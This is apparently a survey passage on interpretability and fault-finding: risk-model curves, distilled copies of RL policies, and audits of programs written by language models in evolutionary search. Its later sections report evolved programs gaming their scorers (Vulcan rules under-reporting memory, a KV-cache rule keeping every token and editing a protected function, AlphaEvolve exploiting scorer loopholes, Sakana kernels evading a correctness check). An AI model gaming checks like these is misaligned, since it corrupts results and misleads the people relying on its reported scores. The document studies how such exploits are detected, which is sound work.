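The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier and more aggressively. They report that the 1990s team had not recognized the lung disease or chest pain patterns.

The team had a readable model and had already found one fault of exactly this kind, but it overlooked two more, which is evidence of how much a reader can miss. The length of the rule lists may be one reason. The six rule sets in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules each, and several rules could vote on the same patient. In the additive model, one graph shows the entire single-feature term for chest pain.

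The faults can also add up. Lengerich and colleagues found that chronic lung disease cut the odds of death by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient with both conditions and asthma, these three terms alone would lower a 10% risk to below 5%.

Other oddities had different causes, which can't be determined from the curves alone. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, leaving no patients in that range. Predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86 and fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, while the fall after 100 is probably a fluke caused by having so few patients that old.

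### Editing a curve

An editor can remove the asthma term by setting it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions overall. Redrawing is harder to justify because the data do not show how much asthma would raise the risk for patients treated at home, so the editor has to get that number from another source.

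*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that lets doctors edit curves on screen without writing code. They can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it or force it to keep rising. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, uses it to edit the pneumonia model's age curve, replacing the sudden jump after 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.

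In a model for childhood sepsis, a physician on the team flattened a dip in risk between 103°F and 104°F. The dip may have appeared because doctors waited to see whether medicine would lower the fever before treating the child for sepsis. The model's target was whether a child received sepsis treatment, so it too reflected what doctors did, which may differ from what the child needed.

The tool shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, but for this kind of fault a good repair can make accuracy worse. It also shows which other features are unusually common among the affected patients, which is useful because an edit changes only one term. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, and if their curves reflect the same intensive care, they will still lower the predicted risk after the asthma term is removed.

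Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse. The new model would still be trained on these patients' survival, so it could learn to associate wheezing or other related features with low risk. The fault would then be spread over several curves and harder to see. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature can change the curves of the others. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests using this effect to repair the model. If the data also recorded whether a patient's asthma had already been treated, a retrained model would probably show that asthma itself raises risk.

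### Searching for the effects of treatment

Lengerich and colleagues used odd curves to find where treatment was changing the outcome. If doctors start an effective treatment when a test result passes some threshold, the death rate may drop suddenly at that point, or sicker patients may do better than healthier ones.

Two statistical tests automated the search. One checks whether a sudden jump explains the deaths better than a smooth slope would. The other checks for places where a rising curve starts to fall, or the reverse. Neither suits a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, which has no curve, so someone still has to know whether the feature should raise or lower the predicted risk.

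In the pneumonia data, they found that risk fell when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney trouble. Caruana and colleagues had printed a creatinine curve for the same patients in 2015 but had not discussed it, noting that they lacked the space to go through every term.

Lengerich and colleagues could check this kind of suspicion in a separate set of intensive-care records that included treatments. In those records too, the risk of death fell at very high creatinine levels, and the use of continuous dialysis rose over the same range. Risk also fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. These matches are stronger evidence than the pneumonia study had for asthma, though they do not prove that the treatments caused the drops.

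The records came from one hospital over three decades, and the drop in risk at high creatinine levels grew over time. Better treatment can therefore make this fault worse, because if more of the sickest patients survive, a model will assign a lower risk to their condition.

### Wrong rules that look right

The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted what every doctor knows. Intensive care had lowered asthmatics' death rate so much that asthma appeared to reduce risk. If the care had been somewhat less effective, the model might have shown asthma raising risk slightly. A doctor would probably have approved that rule, although it would still have understated the danger of sending asthmatics home.

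The same problem can arise wherever doctors choose whom to treat. *Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty* fits additive models to the records of people who had knee replacements, to see how the risk of bad outcomes varies with age. If surgeons accept only the fittest of their oldest patients, the curve will make surgery at that age look safer than it would be for most people. A reader couldn't tell from the curve that it should be steeper, because a gentle rise with age would look normal.

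## Readable copies of neural policies: what copying keeps and loses

Caruana and colleagues could only infer that the pneumonia network had learned the asthma rule. Distillation is a more direct check because it trains a readable model on the network's own outputs. The SCoBots tree for Pong and the INTERPRETER program for Seaquest were both made this way. But a copy can fail to reproduce the network's faults or add new ones.

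### Copying a policy step by step

The obvious way to copy a neural policy is behavior cloning, which here means running the network, recording its action in every state it visits, and fitting a decision tree to the records. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why this can fail. One mistake may take the copy into a state that the network never reached. The records contain no example for that state, so further mistakes become likely.

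Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the states the network visits, and each bad step lowers the reward by at most 1. Over a run of T steps, the copy's total reward can fall short of the network's by as much as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if one mistake never led to another.

Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), also collects examples from the copy's runs:

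1. Run the network and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree and record the states it visits.
4. Label each new state with the action the network would take there.
5. Add the new examples to the old ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation runs.

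With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error on all the collected states and u is the most a single wrong action can add to that cost if the network takes over afterwards. If the network can recover from any wrong action within a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action can lose the game, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behavior cloning.

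DAgger is designed to produce a copy that performs well, which is not quite what someone looking for faults in the network needs. After the first round, all the new examples come from the copy's runs, so some of the tree's branches may be for recovering from mistakes that the network never makes.

### Fidelity, and why it can mislead

For a copy π̂ of a network π, fidelity over n states s₁ to sₙ is

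F = (1/n) Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. The result depends on whether the states come from the network's runs or the copy's.

Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally, however much it matters. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example that amounts to a corridor with an agent in the middle. The best policy walks left and, one cell before the end, steps down to a large prize. A copy that always goes left agrees with this policy in every cell but one, yet misses the prize and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a second prize at the other end that is less than one point smaller.

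Their method, VIPER, therefore adds weights to DAgger. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and let V(s) be the total from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is the cost of the worst action available there:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected examples, choosing states in proportion to their weights. If the worst action lowers the score by 20 points in one state and by 0.1 in another, the first state will appear 200 times as often.

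Even complete agreement does not show how the original policy decides. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which they describe as applying set amounts of fertilizer on set days after planting. The resulting program chose the same amount as the expert every time, but its first test subtracts the days since planting from a measure of nitrogen, which the expert presumably never did.

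### Small copies and large ones

Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, to score a perfect 21 in Pong. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the copy had 9,757. Marton and colleagues point out that VIPER's trees of about 1,000 nodes are better suited to automatic verification than to reading. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

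The weights seem to help less when the tree is small enough to read. In LunarLander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, Marton and colleagues limited trees to a depth of 8 and got average scores of −169 with VIPER and −150 with a simpler version of DAgger. Kohler and colleagues also found no advantage from the weights in the original Atari Pong when they compared trees with the same number of nodes. They suggest that the network's estimates of Q may have been poor, or that their own trees differed too much from VIPER's.

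INTERPRETER makes small trees more capable by letting each test use the difference between two inputs, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's height. Seaquest's 172 inputs form 14,706 pairs. To reduce the number of possible tests, INTERPRETER drops inputs that never change during play, which leaves 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs.

Dropping inputs that never change could hide a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the ladders never move, so their positions are dropped from the inputs and appear only as fixed numbers in the rules. A reader then can't tell whether the network detects the ladders or has memorized where they are. In DistShift, the same step would remove the goal's position if it were an input.

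INTERPRETER's 64-node programs matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games. But no program of that size or smaller matched the network in Tennis, or on the simulated robots Walker2d and Hopper. In Tennis, the network seems to have used different strategies on the two sides of the net. Kohler and colleagues fitted a separate 32-node program for each side, and the pair did better than a single 64-node program.

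### How much performance copies lose

Marton and colleagues measured how much performance copying loses in five control tasks. They distilled their best network for each task into trees with a maximum depth of 5 or 8. They also trained trees directly with SYMPOL, the method that produced the DistShift tree. Each score below is an average over 25 test runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Network | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Tree trained directly |
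|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Average number of nodes | | 60 | 292 | 51 |

Cohen's d measures the loss by dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. The average d between the trained network and its copy was 3.4 at depth 5 and 2.5 at depth 8.

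Two tasks account for much of these averages. At depth 5, d was 13.1 for Pendulum and 4.8 for LunarLander, but only 0.6 for CartPole and 0.7 for Acrobot. In MountainCar, the copy did slightly better than the network. The measure can also rise when a copy improves. In LunarLander, the deeper copy scored higher than the shallower one, but its d was also higher, at 8.2, presumably because its scores varied less.

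Training a tree directly avoids the loss from copying, but the tree may not perform well enough to use. SYMPOL's score of −57 in LunarLander was the best of any readable policy, but far below the network's 241 and the 200 that normally counts as solving the task. A developer who needs the spacecraft to land would deploy the network and have only a copy of it to read.

Marton and colleagues argue that when a copy loses information, someone reading it cannot be sure of interpreting the real policy. This concern is weaker for DistShift, their example of a hidden fault, where the copies scored almost the same as the network (0.952 and 0.954, against 0.951). But similar scores do not guarantee similar rules, and a copy that scores higher than its network, as both did here, must be doing something different.

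Copies perform poorly when a tree is a poor approximation of the original policy, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of trained networks, using linear formulas, trees and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks. On simulated robots and Atari games, copies made with even the best method performed worse than the originals on average, and no copy solved Seaquest.

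The 2025 study also estimated how hard each copy would be to read by translating it into plain Python, then measuring the time needed to compute one action and the size of the whole program. The two measures can give different results, because following one path through a large tree is quick but reading the whole tree is not. By size, a small neural network could count as more readable than a tree. No type of copy was best in every environment. A small network offered the best balance of score and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. The study compares copies with their originals by reward, so it doesn't show whether the copies keep the originals' faults.

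### A constructed example: the exploit that disappears

A copy can be almost perfect and still miss the one behavior a reader needs to see. Suppose a network uses an exploit in 1 of every 2,000 states it visits and behaves normally in the rest. A developer collects 10,000 samples, about five of which show the exploit, and fits a tree whose leaves must each contain at least 20 samples.

Five exploit samples are too few for a leaf of their own, so they share one with at least 15 ordinary samples. A leaf outputs the most common action among its samples, which will normally be the ordinary one, so the copy omits the exploit. If the copy matches the policy everywhere else, its fidelity is 1,999/2,000, or 99.95%.

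More samples would help, since 40,000 would include about 20 from the exploit. But a limit on the number of leaves can have the same effect as a minimum leaf size. INTERPRETER collects 100,000 samples over ten rounds, which might include 50 from such an exploit. A program with 64 nodes has only about 32 leaves, and the fitting algorithm will probably find tests elsewhere that correct more than 50 errors. The later samples also come from the copy's runs, which may never reach the exploit if doing so takes a sequence of moves that the copy never learned.

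VIPER's weights could restore the exploit to the tree. Suppose the worst action loses 50 points in an exploit state and 1 point in an ordinary state. The five exploit samples then have a total weight of 250, compared with 9,995 for the rest, and would make up about 244 of the 10,000 samples in a new training set. That is enough for the tree to give the exploit its own leaf, but the 244 samples only repeat the same five states, so the tree may get the exact condition for the exploit wrong.

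A gap in score between the network and its copy is another clue that the copy lacks the exploit. If runs last 1,000 steps, the network uses the exploit about once every two runs. If each use earns 50 points, a copy without the exploit would score about 25 points less per run. However, copies also lose points for many reasons unrelated to exploits, as the LunarLander and Pendulum results show.

### A constructed example: the shortcut that was never there

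A copy can also suggest a fault that the network does not have. Suppose a network plays Pong by watching the ball and ignores the opponent, but reacts a few frames late. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a similar delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 99%. A decision tree trained to copy the network receives only the current positions of the ball and paddle, so it may use the paddle's height as a substitute for the ball's height a few frames earlier. Someone reading the tree could then wrongly conclude that the network follows the opponent.

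In 10,000 samples, a test on the ball's height might predict 9,940 of the network's actions and a test on the opponent's height 9,960, so the fitting algorithm would choose the second test. A reader would then suspect the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in Pong, although this network doesn't use it. More samples of ordinary play wouldn't correct the tree, because the opponent's height predicts the network's delayed actions better than the ball's height does.

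The reverse mistake can also happen, where the network follows the opponent but the tree tests the ball. In the Pong experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the tree could not show the opponent shortcut because its inputs left out the opponent. The original network, a DQN, saw the whole screen, while the tree received only the position and movement of the ball and of the agent's own paddle. The tree still achieved the same perfect score, so a reader could easily have concluded that the network ignored the opponent. Yet the DQN that Blüml and colleagues later tested lost heavily when the opponent stood still.

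A tester can find out whether the network's action follows the ball or the opponent by separating the two inputs. The tester can freeze the opponent, or use the labeling step of DAgger on artificial states. That step only requires the network to supply an action, so the tester can place the ball high and the opponent low, then check which one the action follows. The answer may be unreliable if the artificial state is very different from the states the network was trained on, so it is safer to check the result in actual play.

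### Copies that showed a fault

Bastani and colleagues report a fault in a copy that its original did not have. They used a simplified Pong in which a single paddle at the bottom of a box keeps a ball from falling out. The network and its 31-node copy both played perfectly in ordinary runs. An automatic solver then searched for a starting position from which the copy would lose, and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

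The network did not fail from that position, though Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures. They examined the copy's mistake by hand, added one test at the top of the tree, and used the solver to prove that the repaired tree never loses this simplified game. The check found a real fault for a developer deploying the tree, but the same result would have been a false alarm for a developer deploying the network.

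In another case, a copy revealed a weakness in a high-scoring network. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) copied the best LunarLander agent in a public collection into a tree with 450 leaves, grown from 100,000 recorded steps. Each leaf predicts the agent's action, the future reward and how the state will change next.

The tree's 450 leaves were too many to read one by one, so Bewley and Lawry plotted its predictions against position, speed and tilt. The task is symmetric, but the agent got more reward when it landed from the left. From the right, it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, and then had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to one side. Bewley and Lawry call the policy "chronically asymmetric" despite its high reward.

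This is clumsiness rather than specification gaming, since the reward penalizes the wasted movement. The plots also relied on predictions of reward and movement, which a tree that copied only actions would lack. Much of the evidence came from paths that Bewley and Lawry simulated with the tree. Running the network itself from mirrored starting positions would be a more direct test, and anyone who thought to check for symmetry could do it without a copy.

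### Comparing a copied score with real outcomes

A copy shows what a model does, but the reader still needs a standard to judge that behavior against. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses real outcomes as the standard. Its method is for auditors who have a company's risk scores but cannot run or inspect the model that produced them.

The auditor trains two additive models, of the type used for pneumonia, on the same people and features. One predicts the company's score, and the other predicts what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Where necessary, the auditor first rescales the scores to match the scale of the outcomes. For each feature j, the auditor then subtracts one curve from the other:

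dⱼ(x) = sⱼ(x) − oⱼ(x),

where sⱼ is the curve from the copied score and oⱼ the curve from the outcomes. A positive value means that the score assigns more risk at that point than the outcomes justify. Confidence intervals help to separate real differences from noise. Additive models suit this comparison because there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

Tan and colleagues first checked the copies against scores whose makeup they knew. One score predicted whether people stopped by New York police had weapons. It gave 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The copy recovered these three values from 126,457 stops with 40 features and gave every other feature zero. For a Chicago police score, the researchers deliberately included eight features that the police said they did not use, and the copy gave them no importance.

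They then examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The two models showed very similar effects for prior offenses but different effects for age, race and gender. For example, the score rated people aged 18 and 19 as low risk, while in the outcome data risk appeared highest for the young. It also rated African Americans as higher risk, and white people as lower risk, than the outcomes warranted.

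The COMPAS copy, however, was much less faithful than the others. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a more complex model did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, which suggests that the data lacked features COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the copy and the outcome model made large errors on the same people. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, both models should make large errors on the people for whom it matters. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Some of the apparent differences by age, race or gender could therefore reflect the missing features.

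The method also depends on the outcomes being a sound standard, and Tan and colleagues warn that historical discrimination may have distorted the COMPAS outcomes. The method would not have exposed the asthma rule, because a copy of the pneumonia network and a model of the recorded deaths would probably both show asthma lowering the risk, leaving almost no difference between them for the auditor to notice.

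## Programs written by language models: scorer faults found in the code

A readable copy of a network can lose the network's faults or add new ones. This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes the program, because the code a person reads is the code that will run. Several research teams now search for programs this way. In four published cases, the search found programs that scored well only because of a fault in the scorer, the program that grades the candidates.

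### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a prominent example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. People write a scorer and a few simple starting programs.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes altered versions.
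4. The scorer runs each new program and gives it a number.
5. The best new programs join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

The scorer does the same job as a reward function, and its designers can misspecify it in the same ways. An exploit can arise by accident. If the language model makes a mistake that raises the score, the loop keeps the mistake and builds on it, as it would with a real improvement.

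A reader can inspect both the winning program and the scorer, but either can be hard to follow. AlphaEvolve's programs can be hundreds of lines long. In its usual mode, each program searches for a good mathematical object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. Georgiev and colleagues say that these programs are hard to interpret, so they mostly study the objects the programs find.

### Vulcan: cache rules that under-reported their memory

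A cache is a small, fast store for data that a program is likely to use again. When the cache is full, an eviction rule determines what to remove. The simplest common rule, FIFO (first in, first out), removes whatever has been there longest.

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to write eviction rules for the cache simulator libCacheSim, one in each of fifty search rounds. The scorer ran every rule on ten recordings of real disk requests and reported how often the requested object was missing from the cache.

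Most eviction rules store information about each object, such as when a program last used it. This information takes up memory, so the simulator counts it against the size of the cache. However, the simulator doesn't measure how much memory the information uses. Each rule's code sets a variable for the number of bytes stored per object, and the simulator uses that number to check whether a new object will fit. A rule that sets the number too low gets a larger cache than competing rules.

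The rules stated 16 bytes while using up to 40. In simplified form, with invented names, such a rule might contain:

```
notes for each object:
    last_use, use_count, time_added, size_class, priority    (5 × 8 = 40 bytes)

metadata_size = 16
```

The advantage depends on object size. A cache of 1,000,000 bytes has room for 7,142 100-byte objects if each carries 40 bytes of notes. If the rule declares only 16 bytes, the simulator admits 8,620, or 21% more. With 4,096-byte objects, the gain is under 1%.

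According to the paper's appendix, manual inspection found under-reporting in all fifty rules. The rules had appeared to beat FIFO by 3% to 5.1%, a gain that Dwivedula and colleagues attribute partly to the extra memory. How much the extra memory contributed is unclear, because the main text describes the experiment differently. In that account, several rules under-reported, including the best one, which beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66% after the researchers corrected the figures by hand.

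The paper describes the under-reporting both as a bug and as reward hacking. If all fifty rules under-reported, the search can't have produced the behavior by favoring those rules over accurate ones, since it had no accurate ones to compare. More likely, the language model neglected the variable from the start and the scorer never penalized the error.

This is a clear case of a fault found by reading the code. An improvement of 3% to 5.1% is believable, so the score did not look suspicious. Testing on more recordings would not have revealed the fault, because the rules would have had the same extra memory in each. Measuring the memory each rule actually used would have exposed them all, but someone would first have had to doubt the stated figure.

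Dwivedula and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that can explore the simulator's code and run its own tests. Its ten rules did not under-report memory, but several overwrote values that the simulator allows them only to read. One rule could also release the same piece of memory twice (a double-free bug), which can crash a program. The simulator removes objects in two ways, and the bug affected only the one that the scorer never used, so the scores could not have revealed it even if the researchers had added more recordings.

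The paper argues that people cannot review programs by hand when a search produces them in large numbers, so its remedy is to limit what the language model writes rather than to read more of it. In Vulcan, the system it proposes, the model writes only a short function that rates how valuable each object is to keep, and trusted code handles the memory. One example given to the model adds the time of an object's last use to ten times its number of uses, then subtracts a penalty based on recent evictions. Because a function like this no longer reports its memory use, it cannot report a false figure.

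### A language-model cache that kept everything

Language models also have a cache. For every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt, the model stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses each time it produces another token. With long prompts, this key-value cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so engineers look for rules that discard the keys and values of the least useful tokens.

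In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate had one function that rated the tokens and another that chose which to keep. The scorer measured how well a language model did on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that test its use of long texts. In the final evaluation, the rules were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, leaving about 490 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt.

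Two of the searches produced rules that scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with its entire cache, so discarding most of it seemed to have barely lowered the score. Poudel and colleagues were suspicious of this, so they used a probe to record which tokens the rules kept and found that both rules kept all of them.

Only then did the researchers find the cause in the code. The original function ended with the first line below, and the evolved version with the second:

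```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

Here `k` is the number of tokens to keep. The `argpartition` command rearranges the positions of the tokens so that the `k` highest-rated ones come last, and `[-k:]` then keeps only the last `k` positions. Suppose four tokens have ratings of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, and `k` is 2. Counting from zero, the command might return the positions 2, 0, 3, 1. The original line keeps 3 and 1, the positions of the two highest ratings. Without `[-k:]`, the function returns all four positions.

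The scorer accepted the list without checking its length. It measured the quality of the answers but relied on each rule to stay within the memory limit, much as libCacheSim relied on each rule to report its own memory use.

Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and reran both rules, which then scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best hand-designed methods scored about 70, and FRC, the rule the team eventually proposed, scored 84.6. The exploit had therefore given the same score to a fairly ordinary rule and a very poor one.

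The same exploit appeared in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. At round 1,073, the best rule scored 90.7 at slightly lower compression, close to FRC's 91.2. At round 1,264, a new rule became the best with a score of 95.6, again about the same as the full cache. It too was missing the `[-k:]`, but this time the change was in a function that the language model was not supposed to edit.

Comments in the program marked which part was open to editing. OpenEvolve did not enforce these markers when it applied changes, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them. A human reader who trusted the markers would have checked only the formula for rating tokens, which had nothing wrong with it, and skipped the function that had changed.

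The score prompted the investigation both times. By the standard set out at the start, reading explained this fault but did not catch it. The faulty line is short enough that a programmer who knows `argpartition` could have caught it, but counting the returned positions is easier and works on every candidate. The improved scorer counts them and also checks that no position appears twice or falls outside the prompt. If a rule fails any of these checks, the scorer rejects it as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

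### AlphaEvolve: a score better than the best possible

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and report a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited loopholes in the setup. Some loopholes arose because the scorer checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the scorer tests it at 1,000 points, the function can dip below zero between them.

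A problem about triangles in networks shows how gaps between points can cause scoring errors. In a large network of dots, some joined by lines, the edge density ρ is the share of all pairs of dots that are joined, and the triangle density is the share of all groups of three dots in which every pair is joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density at each edge density. Mathematicians already knew the answer, so this tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

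AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each described by a list of numbers. The scorer plotted each network as a point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis, and joined neighboring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, and lower was better.

Straight lines are a mistake here because parts of the true curve bulge upward. At ρ = 1/2, a network can avoid triangles altogether. At ρ = 2/3, the lowest possible triangle density is 2/9, or 0.222. Halfway between them, at ρ = 7/12, the proven formula gives

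(2 − 2√0.5)(2 + √0.5)² / 36 ≈ 0.119.

At the same edge density, a straight line between the two end points gives a triangle density of 0.111. No network with that edge density has so few triangles, but the scorer gave credit as if one did. AlphaEvolve's programs placed their points so that the straight lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake when the area came out smaller than the area under the proven curve. They replaced the straight lines with a bound that is always valid. From each point, the new scorer draws a flat line leftward and a line rising rightward with a slope of 3, then measures the area that lies beneath all of these lines. With only the two end points above, the right-hand point gives 0.222 at ρ = 7/12 and the left-hand point gives 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, so the bound there is the smaller value, 0.222. That value is too high,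 but the bound is never impossibly low, and it improves as the program adds points. With this scorer, the search converged to the correct curve.

Reading the evolved program would probably not have exposed the fault, which was in the scorer. The program's task was to choose 100 networks, and every network it produced was genuine. Georgiev and colleagues had told AlphaEvolve only to find lists of numbers, not what the problem was. A mathematician reading the scorer could have found the error by asking whether the straight lines were justified.

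Georgiev and colleagues found another exploit in a similar way. In their first experiment, they let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function, and the scorer estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that made the estimates badly wrong and the scores impossibly high. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which leave less room for such errors.

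People can recognize a score as impossible only if they know the limit. Many of the 67 problems were unsolved, so a false record on them could look like a discovery. The researchers therefore also tried to close loopholes in advance. In a search for long cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to fall inside a fixed box, because solutions with nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise benefit from rounding errors far away. For another problem, they wrote a second scorer that used exact fractions, which was slower but more reliable than the usual rounded arithmetic.

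### Sakana AI: an exploit found after the announcement

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) present it in *The AI CUDA Engineer* as a way to make AI models cheaper to run. The system translates code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels and then searches for faster versions. In *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own.

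The paper is dated February 20. By February 22, Sakana had posted a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces with links to a public archive of the kernels. The company said its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It credited readers who had tested the kernels, naming one, main_horse.

Sakana's wording suggests that running the code exposed the problem, although Clark says the user examined the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the original code was wrong in a "subtle way", which suggests that reading it helped to explain the failure.

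The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated benchmark for AI-written kernels, describes an exploit that fits Sakana's account. The scorer first runs a trusted program to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel and compares the results. If the kernel's output occupies the same memory that held the right answer, that answer is still there, so a kernel that does nothing will pass and seem extremely fast.

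An empty kernel should be easy to recognize, but one that computes only part of its output, perhaps because it divides the work incorrectly, is much harder to spot. Old values in memory could fill in the rest of the output. To see why such a kernel passes, a reader would also need to know how the scorer reuses memory. Overwriting that memory before each run would remove the exploit without anyone reading the kernels.

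The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists two tricks that are easier to see in code. Some models write a real kernel but never call it, and others skip the kernel and call a ready-made library function. Both pass the correctness check because the program's output is correct. A reader can find either by checking which functions the program calls.

Sakana's system had produced readable code, but the company still relied on in-house testing and announced speedups that outside analysis failed to confirm (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Publishing the kernels helped because it let outsiders test them within days, but by then the claims were already public.

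### What gave the faults away

| Case | First sign of trouble | What was wrong | A check that would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan's cache rules | Manual inspection of the code | A stated size did not match the notes kept | Measure the memory used |
| Language-model cache | A score almost equal to the full cache's | The step that discards tokens was missing | Count the tokens kept |
| AlphaEvolve's triangles | A score better than the proven best | The scorer joined points with straight lines | Use a bound that is always valid |
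| Sakana's kernels | Tests by outside users | The scorer's correctness check could be avoided | Clear the memory before each run |

In two of the four cases, researchers found the fault after noticing a suspicious score, which they could compare with a limit. A compressed cache should not match a full one, and no network can beat a proven minimum. Kernel speeds also have limits, since a processor can do only so much work per second, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab advises developers to check whether a claimed speedup makes sense. But an exploit does not always produce a suspicious score. The one in Vulcan's rules produced a modest gain that nobody had reason to doubt, and researchers found it only by reading the rules.

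The reader also had to notice different things in each case. The missing `[-k:]` is visible in a single line to someone who knows the command. Vulcan's false figure looks harmless until the reader adds up the notes stored elsewhere in the program. For the triangle problem, only the scorer's code was worth reading.

These cases cannot show how often reading the code reveals a fault, because faults that nobody noticed would not have been published. Modest exploits in code that nobody read are the most likely to be missing. Estimating the number of unnoticed faults would require auditing whole collections of evolved programs, including those whose scores look ordinary.

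## Audits of many evolved programs: reading, re-running and automatic checks

A search can produce more programs than anyone will read, so researchers usually start with the highest-scoring ones, where exploits also collect. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested whether evolving programs works better than asking a language model for new ones from scratch when both methods use the same number of tokens. They ran each of three search strategies 40 times on each of five tasks, and each run produced 200 programs, for a total of 120,000. Exploits among the winners would distort the comparison, so they checked whether the winning programs did their tasks.

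### Re-running the leading programs

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task, and one of the three also accepted false prices.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program had this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Serving a language model (PRISM) | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
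| Copying data between clouds (Cloudcast) | A plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between clouds (Cloudcast) | A plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Two geometry problems | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each |

The Cloudcast rows cover only 113 runs because seven of the winning programs would not run again. The scorers for the two geometry problems check the program's output themselves, and no exploit passed those checks.

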